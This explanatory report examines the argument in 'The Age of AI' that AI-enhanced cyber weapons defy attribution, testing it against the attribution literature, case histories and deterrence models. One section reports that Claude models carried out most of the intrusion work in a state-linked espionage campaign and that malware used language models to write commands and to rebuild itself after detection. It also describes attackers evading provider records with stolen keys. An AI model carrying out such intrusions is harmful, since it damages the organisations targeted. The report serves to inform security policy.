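# Cyber attribution as an analogy for AI weapons in "The Age of AI"

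## What The Age of AI says about nuclear, cyber and AI weapons

*The Age of AI* (2021) is a short book on how artificial intelligence may change knowledge, politics and war. Its authors are Henry Kissinger, national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Daniel Huttenlocher, dean of the college of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the fifth chapter, on security and world order, and again in the seventh and last, they compare AI with nuclear and cyber weapons and find that it has more in common with cyber weapons. They infer that the methods the United States and the Soviet Union used to avoid nuclear war will not work for AI without substantial rethinking.

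Deterrence means discouraging an adversary from attacking. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison describe the nuclear version, in which a state threatens harm far greater than anything the attacker could gain and needs both the means and the will to carry out the threat. This is deterrence by punishment. A defender can also deter by denial, which means making an attack unlikely to succeed or not worth the effort.

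Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an attack. It has levels, from the machine the attacker used up to the person or government that ordered the attack, and an investigator can reach the lower levels without reaching the top. Verification means checking what weapons or capabilities a state has, or whether it is keeping an agreement.

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), define the last term, arms control, as agreement among states to control a weapon at any stage from research to use, including agreements that cover only one feature or application of the weapon. Kissinger and Allison also count tacit constraints, and give as an early example the informal understanding that neither superpower would interfere with the other's surveillance of its territory. Their looser sense suits the book better, since much of what it proposes for AI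 is closer to an understanding than to a treaty.

### The argument in steps

Put in order, the reasoning of chapters 5 and 7 runs like this:

1. Nuclear weapons were measurable. "Warheads could be counted, and their yields were known," Kissinger and colleagues write in chapter 5. Each side could estimate what a war would cost it, and each could check whether the other was keeping to an agreed number.
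2. Cyber weapons are not measurable in this way, because they work by being hidden (chapter 5). A typical intrusion tool exploits a flaw that the victim has not noticed. A state that put the tool on display would be telling the victim what to repair.
3. The attacker may be hidden as well. The example in chapter 5 is a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a server with requests until it can no longer answer its real users. While this is going on it may be impossible, "at least in the moment", to tell who is doing it.
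4. AI is the first technology to be "dual-use, easily spread, and potentially substantially destructive" (chapter 5). Dual-use means having both civilian and military uses.
5. AI joined to cyber weapons makes the attacker harder still to find. In chapter 7 the authors write that "as they move through networks, these weapons defy attribution". They add that terrorists might mount AI attacks and falsely attribute them to states, which is a form of false flag, an attack made to look like someone else's work.
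6. Deterrence and arms control as the Cold War knew them therefore do not carry over to AI. Arms control will be harder to achieve than it was for nuclear weapons, and the authors hold that it is imperative anyway.

Steps 3 and 5 both concern attribution, but they differ in strength. The chapter 5 claim is only that a government may not know who is attacking it during the attack, so it could still find out the next week or the next year. The phrase in chapter 7 has no such time limit. The difference matters to a state that means to punish an attacker, because it can wait for the answer if the chapter 5 version is right, but waiting would be useless if the chapter 7 version is.

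Step 4 tests whether a technology is destructive enough, has civilian uses and spreads easily. Nuclear technology meets the first two conditions, since bombs are destructive and reactors give the underlying science a civilian use, but it does not spread easily. Kissinger and Allison point to the complex infrastructure that a weapons programme needs, from enriching uranium to designing the device. Software has civilian uses and costs almost nothing to copy, so if AI is the first technology to meet all three conditions, cyber weapons must not be destructive enough. Yet in *World Order* (2014), Kissinger warned that a lone actor with a computer could "disable and potentially destroy critical infrastructure". Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations quotes this passage in *Kissinger on Cyberspace*, but thought it exaggerated and called cyberattacks mainly an economic threat. Segal's view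 is consistent with the book's claim that AI is the first such technology. If Kissinger was right in 2014, however, cyber weapons met all three conditions before AI did, and AI is new only in degree.

The table below compares the three kinds of weapon. The entries on visibility and traceability for cyber and AI weapons come from the book. The entries on dual use and spread also draw on Kissinger and Allison and on a Hoover Institution essay that summarises Kissinger's late thinking on AI and cyber weapons. The entries on cyber destructiveness and nuclear traceability are inferences, the first for the reason just given and the second because Cold War strategy mostly took traceability for granted.

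| | Nuclear weapons | Cyber weapons | AI weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use | In part: reactors have civilian uses, warheads do not | Yes, which blurs their status as weapons | Yes, even more than cyber |
| Ease of spread | Low: needs large and complex infrastructure | High: cheap to acquire | High: cheap, fast and hard to detect |
| Destructiveness | Enormous, and known in advance | By implication, less than strategic | Potentially substantial, and uncertain even to the owner |
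| Visibility | High: others can count them | Low: they work by being hidden | Low: hard to track and verify |
| Traceability | Assumed: a threat to retaliate needs a known attacker | Poor, at least during the attack | Poor where AI is joined to cyber weapons; no general claim |

A government that builds a conventional cyber weapon has a fair idea of what it has built. AI weapons are different because AI systems learn and change. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, "The Age of AI" warns that even the powers wielding an AI weapon "may not know exactly how powerful it is". An inspector with full access to such a weapon might still be unable to put a number on its power, as a nuclear inspector could for a nuclear weapon.

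### Attribution and verification are separate problems

The bottom two rows of the table are easy to conflate, and sympathetic readers of the book have done so. Nathan Gardels's Noema essay, *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, contrasts the silos and warheads that states could once locate and count with cyberattacks launched "from deniable or untraceable addresses anywhere". This compares knowing what a rival owns with knowing who carried out a particular attack.

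The Age of AI limits its claim about attribution to cyber weapons, including those with AI added. Its claim about AI in general is that AI systems are hard to track and verify, which doesn't imply that their use is hard to attribute. A drone that picks its own targets may be very hard to count before a war, since the software that makes it autonomous is invisible from outside, but its wreckage, flight path and choice of target may leave little doubt about who sent it. The book reserves the term "AI weapon" for systems of this sort, which make lethal decisions without a human operator, and uses "AI-enabled weapon" for physical or cyber weapons whose operation AI improves. Most writers use "AI weapons" for both, as this report does here and below.

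The two claims also bear on different policies. A state needs attribution to punish an attack, because it must know who was responsible, and retaliating against the wrong party may start a second conflict. Agreeing on limits requires verification, because a state that cannot check on its rival has a reason to cheat first. A state can have one of these abilities without the other. It might trace every intrusion into its networks without knowing what models its rival is training, or have inspectors in all of the rival's data centres and still be unable to tell who shut down its power grid.

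The division is not perfectly clean. A threat of punishment works only if the other side believes the means exist, so a state that hides all its weapons also weakens its own threats. According to Gizmodo, The Age of AI argues that deterrence and disarmament both depend on predicting how the other side reasons, and that AI disrupts this because it follows its own logic. But the division still works well as a guide to which evidence counts against which part of the argument. For example, better forensic work on cyberattacks would weaken the claim about attribution but would not help arms control.

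### What the authors propose

*The Age of AI* still supports arms control, although steps 1 to 5 could be read as a case for giving up on it. It says the major powers should compete "within a framework of verifiable limits", and that negotiations should leave each side knowing, in general terms, what the other is doing. It also rejects a unilateral halt, arguing that if the United States and its allies stopped work on these capabilities, the result would be "a less balanced world", not a more peaceful one.

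"The Age of AI" also makes more specific proposals, according to Gardels. Leaders of rival countries should speak regularly, and the leading cyber and AI powers should compare their military doctrines so that each understands the other's motives and red lines. Nuclear states should review their fail-safe systems and protect nuclear command and early warning against cyberattack. The major powers should agree on ways to allow more time for decisions in a crisis, so that people, not machines, take any irreversible step. The leading AI powers should also use diplomacy and the threat of force to try to stop others from acquiring AI for "unacceptably destructive purposes".

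Most of these proposals require very little verification. Two governments can explain their doctrines to each other without opening their laboratories to inspection, and a state can review its own fail-safe systems on its own. Only the verifiable limits and the effort against proliferation depend on seeing what others have, which *The Age of AI* describes as hard to do without explaining how to do it.

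At a Council on Foreign Relations lecture (2021) soon after the book was published, Schmidt said that Kissinger's generation worked out its nuclear doctrines only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that he wanted the conversation about AI to come before a disaster. He named the automatic launch of weapons on warning as the most important danger to discuss. Kissinger agreed that the conversation was urgent but noted that a state which warns its rival about a danger may also teach the rival something.

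### Where the argument came from and how reviewers received it

Kissinger made the cyber part of the argument before he became interested in AI. About twenty pages of *World Order* deal with the internet, though he said he was "essentially ignorant" of its technical side. According to Segal, those pages already contain the main elements: a single attacker can strike from "near-complete anonymity", outsiders cannot easily assess a state's capabilities, and the major powers are reluctant to reveal theirs. Like *The Age of AI*, *World Order* proposes a mix of deterrence, mutual restraint and measures to prevent misunderstanding. Segal says Kissinger was not persuaded by sceptics such as Thomas Rid and Jon Lindsay, who thought cyberattacks had limited effects and expected powerful states to be the ones that used them well.

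Kissinger came to the subject of AI through a lecture at the 2016 Bilderberg conference. TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade* reports that Schmidt persuaded him to attend, and Kissinger told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that he had been trying to avoid it. In 2019 the book's future co-authors published an essay in The Atlantic, *The Metamorphosis*, which says that hardly any of the certainties of nuclear strategy survive once AI plays a large part in national security. The problem it describes is opacity, because arms control had relied on disclosure and AI would reward concealment. The essay does not mention anonymous attackers.

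They are also missing from the article on AI arms control that Kissinger and Allison wrote two years after the book. The article lists three differences between AI and nuclear weapons: private companies lead AI's development, AI is digital and so hard to count or observe, and it moves too fast for long negotiations. Attribution is not on the list. Of the book's two claims, only the one about verification also appears in the 2019 essay and the 2023 article. The claim about attribution seems more likely to come from *World Order*.

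Reviews of the security chapter were mixed, and few examined it closely. Russell Glenn (2023), writing for the US Army War College, found little in the book that would be new to people versed in AI but thought its implications for national security worth considering. Joshua Huminski, in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2021), treated the three-part test as the core of the book's case and accepted it, but complained that the book glosses over cyberattacks and has relatively little on China. The thin treatment of cyberattacks is awkward for an argument whose main analogy is cyber weapons. Major Donald Williams, reviewing the book for the US Air Force's Air University, counted the opacity of cyber weapons and the case for mutual restraint among the points relevant to strategists. He doubted, though, that the book's historical examples could show that AI is unlike every earlier technology.

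The harshest review came from John Sutherlin (2023) in Joint Force Quarterly, a US military journal. Sutherlin quoted the book's call for governments, universities and companies to establish limits on AI and responded, "How?" Marc Rotenberg, in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, objected mainly to the book's treatment of AI's advance as inevitable and discussed strategy only briefly. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2021), a leading writer on cyber deterrence, called the book "fascinating". Huminski, Williams, Sutherlin and Rotenberg do not address whether AI-driven cyber weapons really defy attribution.

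## How attackers are identified, and what AI changes

Investigators often identify cyber attackers when they have months to work, though they sometimes blame the wrong party first. This is evidence against the claim in chapter 7 of *The Age of AI* that cyber weapons with AI added "defy attribution". *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), the best-known scholarly account of how investigators do it, treats attribution as a matter of degree, whereas many earlier writers had treated it as a technical problem that an investigator either solves or fails to solve. An investigation reduces uncertainty, and how far it gets depends on the skill, time and political effort that a government puts into it. Governments put in more when the damage is greater, so attackers who do serious harm are more likely to be discovered.

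### The Q Model

Their scheme, the Q Model (the Q stands mainly for "questions"), has three layers of analysis and a last step of communicating the result.

At the tactical layer, investigators ask how the intruder did it. They usually begin with an indicator of compromise, a technical trace such as an internet address, a file whose digital fingerprint matches known malware, or a familiar sequence of actions. From there they reconstruct how the intruder got in, what they searched for, and which servers and tools they used. Attackers reuse servers and code to save effort, which helps investigators link one operation to another. Researchers concluded that whoever wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had also written an espionage tool called Duqu, because the two shared key modules that were not widely available. Investigators also look at habits. US prosecutors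 noted that the servers of five Chinese army hackers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours and language settings are easy to fake. They put more weight on mistakes, such as when a leader of the hacking group Anonymous once forgot to turn on the anonymising service Tor and revealed his real internet address to the FBI.

At the operational layer, analysts work out what kind of actor fits the evidence. They combine the technical findings with political context and other intelligence, and compare competing hypotheses. Stuxnet is again the best example. Its makers needed precise details of the centrifuges at Natanz, four or five software flaws that nobody had yet reported, and probably a set of the same centrifuges to test it on. Rid and Buchanan conclude that probably few governments, and no non-state group, could even have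 tested it.

At the strategic layer, senior analysts and political leaders ask who was responsible and why. They also look for flaws in the conclusions from the lower layers. The evidence is thinner because analysts can rarely infer a motive from code. A small power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at a much bigger one, or an accident during reconnaissance. Certainty therefore tends to fall as an investigation moves up the layers.

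Investigators can attribute an attack more confidently when they draw on a wider range of sources, which intelligence officers call aperture. In 1998 investigators discovered that someone had been stealing files from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities, a campaign they named Moonlight Maze. The FBI was at first overwhelmed. When military intelligence joined in early 1999, it added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. These sources, more than the traces on the hacked machines, let the United States attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

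Even very good evidence can leave open who is ultimately responsible for an attack. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes the machine, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible, and illustrates the difference with an invented case. A Chinese citizen in Greece attacks a Pentagon computer through a hijacked machine in Arkansas. He belongs to a Russian crime gang whose boss recently had dinner with a Russian intelligence officer. Technical work might lead investigators to the computer in Greece, but deciding which country to blame would still be partly a legal and political judgement that more forensic work would not settle.

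Rid and Buchanan treat communication as part of attribution. In October 2012 the US defense secretary, Leon Panetta, hinted that Iran was behind an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco but offered no evidence. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted the five Chinese officers by name, listing victims and dates. The indictment was more persuasive. Publishing details also lets outsiders check and extend the work, as several companies did with Stuxnet, but it can reveal how a government got its information. Publishing evidence matters most for the public, one of three audiences that Nye distinguishes in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, along with the victim's government and the attacker.

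### How long it took, and who got the blame first

In February 1998, while the United States was threatening Iraq with air strikes, someone broke into several unclassified US military networks. The intrusions seemed to come from Harvard and then from universities in Utah and Texas. According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, the deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, told President Clinton that they might be the start of a cyber war, perhaps by Iraq. The investigation, code-named Solar Sunrise, took nearly a month and led to two 16-year-olds in California. According to a document published by the National Security Archive, a teenager in Israel was directing them. Israeli police detained him in March, The Register (2000) reported.

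The theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase followed the same pattern, but more slowly. When the bank disclosed it in 2014 (Nye's article gives the year as 2012), many people blamed Russia, which was then in open dispute with Washington over Ukraine. By November 2015, more than a year later, US prosecutors had identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. In both cases, the first suspect was the country the United States was in dispute with at the time. Rid and Buchanan list such preconceptions among the main sources of error, which is a good reason not to retaliate in the first week after an attack.

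Attribution was much quicker in the Sony Pictures case. Hackers wrecked the company's computers in November 2014, apparently over a film that mocked North Korea's leader, and the FBI named North Korea less than four weeks later. The FBI held back much of its evidence, and many technical experts did not believe its claim. Nye writes that their doubts faded after a press leak suggested that the United States had access to North Korean networks, and that the leak also gave away a sensitive source. Lin adds that the access reportedly included monitoring tools placed there before the attack. That probably explains the speed, but such access only helps against an adversary that a government has already decided to watch.

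The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, was a false flag. Malware disrupted the Wi-Fi and ticketing systems during the opening ceremony on 9 February, and parts of its code resembled the work of the North Korean group that investigators had blamed for the Sony attack. Within about two weeks, US officials had told The Washington Post that Russian military intelligence was responsible. In March, the security company Kaspersky showed that the attackers had forged a hidden record of the tools used to build the malware so that it matched a North Korean sample. The deception confused outside analysts for a few weeks, but the US Justice Department took until October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, to publicly charge six named Russian officers.

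This list includes only solved cases. It leaves out intrusions that nobody traced or noticed, so it does not show how often attribution succeeds. It does show that "defy attribution" is too strong for cyber weapons in general. It also supports the chapter 5 version as about right: the victim may not know who is attacking during the attack.

An attack can be attributed even if no government acknowledges it. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially acknowledged Stuxnet, but Nye writes that it was "widely attributed" to them, and the operational evidence points to a very short list of suspects. Iran seems to have had few doubts about who was responsible, and some analysts believe it launched the denial-of-service attacks on US banks in 2012 and 2013 in retaliation. The makers of Stuxnet could still deny responsibility, which is useful in diplomacy but does not stop a victim from hitting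 back.

### The nuclear comparison

A missile can be traced to where it was launched. A nuclear bomb that a state secretly gives to terrorists is harder to trace, but investigators would still start with more to go on than they would after a cyberattack. Nye points out that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that the isotopes in their materials, which act as a kind of signature, are relatively well known. By contrast, any number of people can write or buy a few lines of malicious code.

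Lieber and Press (2013), in *The Sham of All Fears*, tested whether a state could sponsor nuclear terrorism and stay anonymous. Since there have been no nuclear terrorist attacks, they used a decade of conventional ones. Investigators identified the perpetrators of about 40% of attacks that killed between zero and four people, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and of 73% of those that killed more than 100. For attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major allied country, the figure was 97% (36 of 37). They argue that tracing the group to a sponsor would then be fairly easy, because most groups have only one or two sponsors and, of the states that sponsor terrorism, only Pakistan had a bomb or the material for one.

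The argument relies less on isotopes than one might expect. Press concedes that the reference library of other countries' materials has gaps. In the policy brief that followed, the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, he and Lieber credit the high rates to phone intercepts, informants, routine police work and tips from allies. Investigators solved Moonlight Maze with much the same sources. Nuclear and cyber attribution therefore differ less in method than the book's contrast implies, and more in the number of suspects and the size of the effort. Cyberattacks tend to get less effort because most of them kill nobody, which puts them at the low end of Lieber and Press's scale, where most perpetrators got away with it. An AI-assisted attack that killed hundreds of people would probably get the kind of investigation that succeeds. However, the rates overstate what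 detective work alone can achieve, because terrorists often claim their attacks.

### Who got the blame for AI-run intrusions

The first well-documented case is from September 2025, when Anthropic caught hackers using its Claude models to break into companies and government agencies. According to the company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against roughly 30 targets, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. After a ten-day investigation, Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The Stack quotes the company as having "high confidence" in this attribution, but the published report contains no evidence for it.

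Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, later gave some evidence in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and went quiet on a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had more evidence that he could not share. By the standards of the Q Model, the evidence he gave varies in strength. Office hours are easy to fake, and the targets would interest more than one intelligence service. The overlap in infrastructure is stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

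The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explained that without them other organisations could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic shares indicators privately with partners. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought the hackers "did want to be seen", because a Chinese state group has private models it could use, yet this one chose a closely monitored American model. If she is right, the attack was partly a message to Washington, and the ease of attributing it is little evidence of how easily a state that wants to stay hidden could be identified.

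Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, had reported a smaller case in July 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), officials had received emails from hijacked accounts that impersonated ministry staff and carried malware called LAMEHUG, which used a language model to write its commands. CERT-UA received the first reports on 10 July and a week later blamed APT28, a Russian state hacking group, with medium confidence. It gave no reasons, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025). MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of hacking methods, and by April 2026 the summary of its entry *LAMEHUG* (2026) named APT28 without a confidence level. The entry cites several sources, so later evidence may justify the firmer wording, but organisations also tend to drop hedges when they repeat another's findings.

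Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes its cases in more detail. Anthropic links one campaign against more than 20 mostly Ukrainian and European organisations to Russian state espionage. It cites the targets, the methods, a Russian-speaking operator with the handle "JackPoterz", and public reporting that connects the actor to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic says only that the evidence is "consistent with" that link.

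In another case, the usual difficulty was almost reversed: Anthropic learned a great deal about the people at the keyboard but did not identify Lin's responsible party. It traced an espionage operation against roughly fifty organisations to Chinese speakers probably living in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. It knew that one had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. It did not say who, if anyone, had given them orders. The group's automated document collection matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but all of its hands-on break-ins were against victims inside China, which is odd for a state operation.

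### New evidence, and ways to avoid leaving it

Anthropic does not explain how it learned about the job interviews, but people tell AI assistants such things, and they would never appear in malware. Lin notes that internet providers often know where their subscribers are and how they pay. An AI company is in a similar position, and can also see what the user asked for, in what language and at what hour. In the year to March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse and wrote a summary of what each had done. Such records did not exist when Rid and Buchanan wrote, and they give investigators a view from the attacker's side that once required spying.

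Attackers can make these records less reliable by using someone else's account. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist targeted European political parties for a month using only stolen access keys, rotating them so that the traffic blended in with that of the keys' real owners. Anthropic lists this "cover" among the reasons criminals steal keys, but it still concluded that it was dealing with one French speaker.

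Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model privately, leaving no company with account records to examine. LAMEHUG used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but reached it through the hosting company Hugging Face, which could in principle have logged the requests. If the hackers had run the model on their own server, Hugging Face would have had no requests to log. Open-weight models may be weaker than the best commercial ones, but a competent intelligence service will presumably accept that or build a private model. Provider records will therefore mostly help identify criminals, amateurs, and states that are careless or want attention.

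Losing those records only returns investigators to where they were before 2022, but AI also weakens some of the older evidence. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, investigators have long treated sophistication as a sign of a state, and Anthropic now considers it unreliable because lone operators can run campaigns that needed a skilled team a year earlier. The reasoning that narrowed the list of suspects for Stuxnet is weaker when many attackers have the skill, though it still holds when an attack needs rare equipment or inside knowledge. File fingerprints also go out of date faster. The Russian operation used AI agents that rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it.

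Two further effects are plausible, but the cases above do not show them. If models write most malicious code, it should contain fewer of the author's habits, such as favourite variable names, slang and typing errors. A model that can write in any style should also make false flags easier to create. The Pyeongchang attackers forged one record well but got caught because it did not match the rest of the file. Attackers might use an AI system to check for such inconsistencies before releasing their malware. Imitating a rival's servers, targets and working routine for months would still be hard, and a forger cannot know what the victim's intelligence services have already intercepted.

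However, intercepts could become scarcer, because attackers who use AI need fewer people, which leaves fewer phone calls to overhear and fewer chances of a slip. Klein estimated that the 2025 campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI. AI also helps investigators. Anthropic's team used Claude heavily to get through the data, and ten days is quick for an operation of that size. But attacks are speeding up as well. In one 2026 case, criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. AI therefore strengthens the chapter 5 claim, because more attacks will be over before anyone knows who is behind them. So far it gives much less support to chapter 7, at least for attacks serious enough that a capable government keeps looking.

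### Drones and other physical weapons

Rid and Buchanan observe that Syria could identify Israeli jets from their type and flight path without knowing any pilot's name, whereas investigators of a cyber attack may be able to identify the organisation behind it only by first identifying an individual hacker.

Debris from an attack can show who made the weapons and disprove a false claim of responsibility, but it may not show who gave the order. After Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais were attacked on 14 September 2019, the Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility. Four days later the Saudi defence ministry displayed wreckage from drones and cruise missiles, identified the weapons as Iranian, and said they had come from the north, while Yemen lies to the south. UN experts later agreed that the Houthis had not launched the attack. Iran denied involvement, and the exact launch site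 and the chain of command never became public.

The Abqaiq drones were not AI weapons in any strong sense. If software had let them choose their own targets, most of the evidence would have been the same, including the airframes, engines and direction of approach. Such software could make intent harder to establish, since a government might blame the machine for hitting a wrong target, but that would be a dispute about responsibility between parties who already knew whose weapon it was.

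## How much attribution deterrence needs

Punishment can deter an attacker who will probably escape it, if the penalty is severe enough. A rational attacker holds back when p × C > B, where p is the chance that the victim correctly blames and punishes the attacker, C is the attacker's loss if punished, and B is the gain from attacking. Suppose an attack is worth 10 units to the attacker and p is 10%. A penalty of 15 creates an expected loss of only 1.5, so the attack goes ahead. That penalty would deter the attacker only if p were above two-thirds. A penalty of 500 creates an expected loss of 50, and would still deter the attacker if p fell to 3%.

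*The Age of AI* therefore concludes too quickly that deterrence fails when attackers are hard to identify. But governments cannot raise the penalty, C, as they please. Martin Libicki, in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), a study for RAND, points out that a very heavy penalty for one attack looks disproportionate to onlookers, who do not know what else the culprit got away with. The threat of such a penalty may also be hard to believe, since few states would expect an air strike in return for a stolen database.

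Punishing innocent states also weakens the threat. As Libicki asks, "if innocence does not matter, why be innocent?" If the victim punishes a guilty state 10% of the time but an innocent one 8% of the time, attacking raises the risk of punishment by only two percentage points. With the penalty of 500, attacking therefore raises the expected penalty by only 10, which no longer exceeds the gain.

### Libicki's nine questions

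Libicki lists nine questions for a government that is thinking of retaliating against a cyberattack. He considers the first three critical:

1. Do we know who did it?
2. Can we threaten something the attacker values? Nobody can be sure what a cyberattack will do to a complicated system, and naming the target in advance invites the other side to protect it.
3. Can we do it repeatedly? An attack shows the victim which flaw to repair.
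4. If retaliation does not deter the attacker, will it at least disarm them?
5. Will third parties join in? If other hackers do, the retaliator cannot promise that the attacks will stop when the two governments do.
6. Does retaliation send the right message at home? A power company may spend less on security if the government treats every intrusion as an act of war.
7. How serious must an attack be to justify a response?
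8. Can we avoid escalation?
9. What if the attacker has little worth hitting?

Only the first of Libicki's nine questions is about attribution, so he shares the book's pessimism largely for other reasons. The second, third and ninth are mostly about problems with retaliating in kind, but a government can also respond with indictments, sanctions or military force. Nye notes that the US has officially reserved the right to use all of these since 2011.

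### Libicki's decision matrix

In an appendix, Libicki asks whether a government should promise in advance to retaliate or keep its options open. He uses sample numbers for the harm to that government. The attack counts as 1, and retaliating against the wrong state counts as 5. Retaliating against the right state counts as 0.5 because it risks a wider conflict, or 0.3 if the government had promised to retaliate, because keeping its word improves its credibility. Letting a guilty state go unpunished counts as 1, or 2 if the government had promised to retaliate.

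Suppose a government is 75% sure that its prime suspect carried out an attack, and certain that if not, another state did. If it had promised to retaliate, its expected loss is 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 5 = 1.475 from retaliating and 2 from holding back, so it retaliates. With the same evidence but no promise, its expected loss is 1.625 from retaliating and 1 from holding back, so it holds back.

Each cell of the full matrix below gives the chance of an attack with that quality of evidence, the response with the lower expected loss, and the size of that loss. The chance of no attack is 20% with a promise and 15% without one.

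| Odds that the prime suspect did it | Odds that some state did it | Government that promised to retaliate | Government that made no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30%: hold back, 0 | 30%: hold back, 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 10%: hold back, 1.00 | 10%: hold back, 0.50 |
| 50% | 75% | 15%: hold back, 1.50 | 10%: hold back, 0.75 |
| 50% | 100% | 10%: hold back, 2.00 | 5%: hold back, 1.00 |
| 75% | 75% | 10%: retaliate, 1.48 | 10%: hold back, 0.75 |
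| 75% | 100% | 5%: retaliate, 1.48 | 10%: hold back, 1.00 |
| 90% | 100% | No such attacks | 5%: retaliate, 0.95 |
| 100% | 100% | No such attacks | 5%: retaliate, 0.50 |

Libicki assumes that the promise prevents a few attacks and makes the remaining attackers hide better, so the clear-cut cases in the last two rows disappear. The expected loss, including the harm from the attacks themselves, is 1.55 with the promise and 1.27 without it. (Libicki prints about 1.22 instead of 1.27, but his rows add up to 1.27.) The chance of hitting the wrong state rises from 0.5% to 3.75% with the promise, because a government that has promised to act will act on weaker evidence.

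Libicki himself says that invented numbers "prove nothing", and changing one of them reverses the result. If the harm to the victim were more than about 6.5 instead of 1, with everything else the same, the promise would be the better policy, because preventing even a few attacks would outweigh the extra mistakes. So the case for an explicit threat is strongest for the most destructive attacks, which are the ones *The Age of AI* warns about.

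### Deterrence without a culprit

Nye thinks Cold War images of massive retaliation have made people define deterrence too narrowly. He describes four ways to discourage a cyberattack: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms.

Denial reduces the attacker's expected gain. Good defences stop most unskilled attackers and use up the time of others, and a victim that can recover quickly is a less attractive target. None of this requires knowing who the attacker is. But Nye accepts that a major intelligence agency will get through most defences eventually.

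Entanglement means interdependence that makes an attack hurt the attacker as well as the victim. If China shut down the US power grid, for example, it would damage its own economy, whether or not anyone traced the attack to China. Nye's evidence that governments weigh such harm comes from finance. In 2009, the Chinese army urged its government to sell dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. The central bank objected that this would hurt China, and the government sided with the bank. North Korea trades little with the rest of the world, so entanglement restrains it much less.

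Norms deter because a state that breaks a widely shared rule, such as one against attacking civilian infrastructure in peacetime, loses standing with others. This requires some attribution, as Nye says, because observers have to know whom to condemn. Weak attribution therefore weakens norms and punishment but leaves denial and entanglement intact. A victim can still punish an unknown attacker in one way, by publishing the attacker's code so that everyone repairs the flaw it exploits, which may make an expensive weapon useless.

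How much proof a government needs also depends on which of Nye's three audiences it has to convince. The victim's own government wants high confidence, but it can rely on secret intelligence. The public at home and abroad may want evidence it can check. The attacker knows what it did but has to guess how much the victim knows, so a reasonable fear of discovery may be enough to deter it before an attack. It is harder to convince the attacker afterwards that retaliation was a response to the attack. Libicki points out that a guilty state may have got away with similar attacks for years, and will wonder why the victim is responding now. If it decides that the real reason was a trade dispute, it will not learn that hacking leads to retaliation.

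In *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, Blagden (2020) argues that a victim can sometimes punish an attacker it cannot name. An attacker who wants to force a change in policy has to reveal what it wants, and the victim can then damage that interest. If an unidentified NATO member attacked Russia, Russia could retaliate against something all NATO members value. The argument covers only attacks that come with a demand or serve a recognisable cause. Such retaliation also punishes innocent allies, as Blagden admits. This brings back Libicki's problem, because a NATO member that expects to suffer for its allies' attacks has less reason to refrain from its own.

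Jon Lindsay's *Tipping the Scales* (2015) uses a formal model to explain why anonymous attacks are common against low-value targets and rare against high-value ones. An ambitious attack usually needs more preparation and deception, which give the attacker more chances to make a mistake. The victim of a serious attack will also spend more to find and punish the culprit. Neither applies to petty theft or vandalism, where a full investigation would cost more than the damage. Lindsay concludes, in a line that Nye quotes, that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else."

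AI could weaken the first half of Lindsay's explanation by enabling attacks by smaller teams, which make fewer mistakes, but the second half does not depend on the attacker's tools.

### When better attribution backfires

Most of this work treats deterrence as a contest between one attacker and one victim. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a victim with several possible attackers, who can hide behind one another. The victim can make three kinds of error. In a false alarm, the victim perceives an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, which turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch. In a detection failure, the victim misses an attack, as when Iran blamed the damage from Stuxnet on faulty parts, incompetence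 or sabotage by insiders. In a misidentification, the victim blames the wrong party, as when some US officials suspected Iraq in the Solar Sunrise case.

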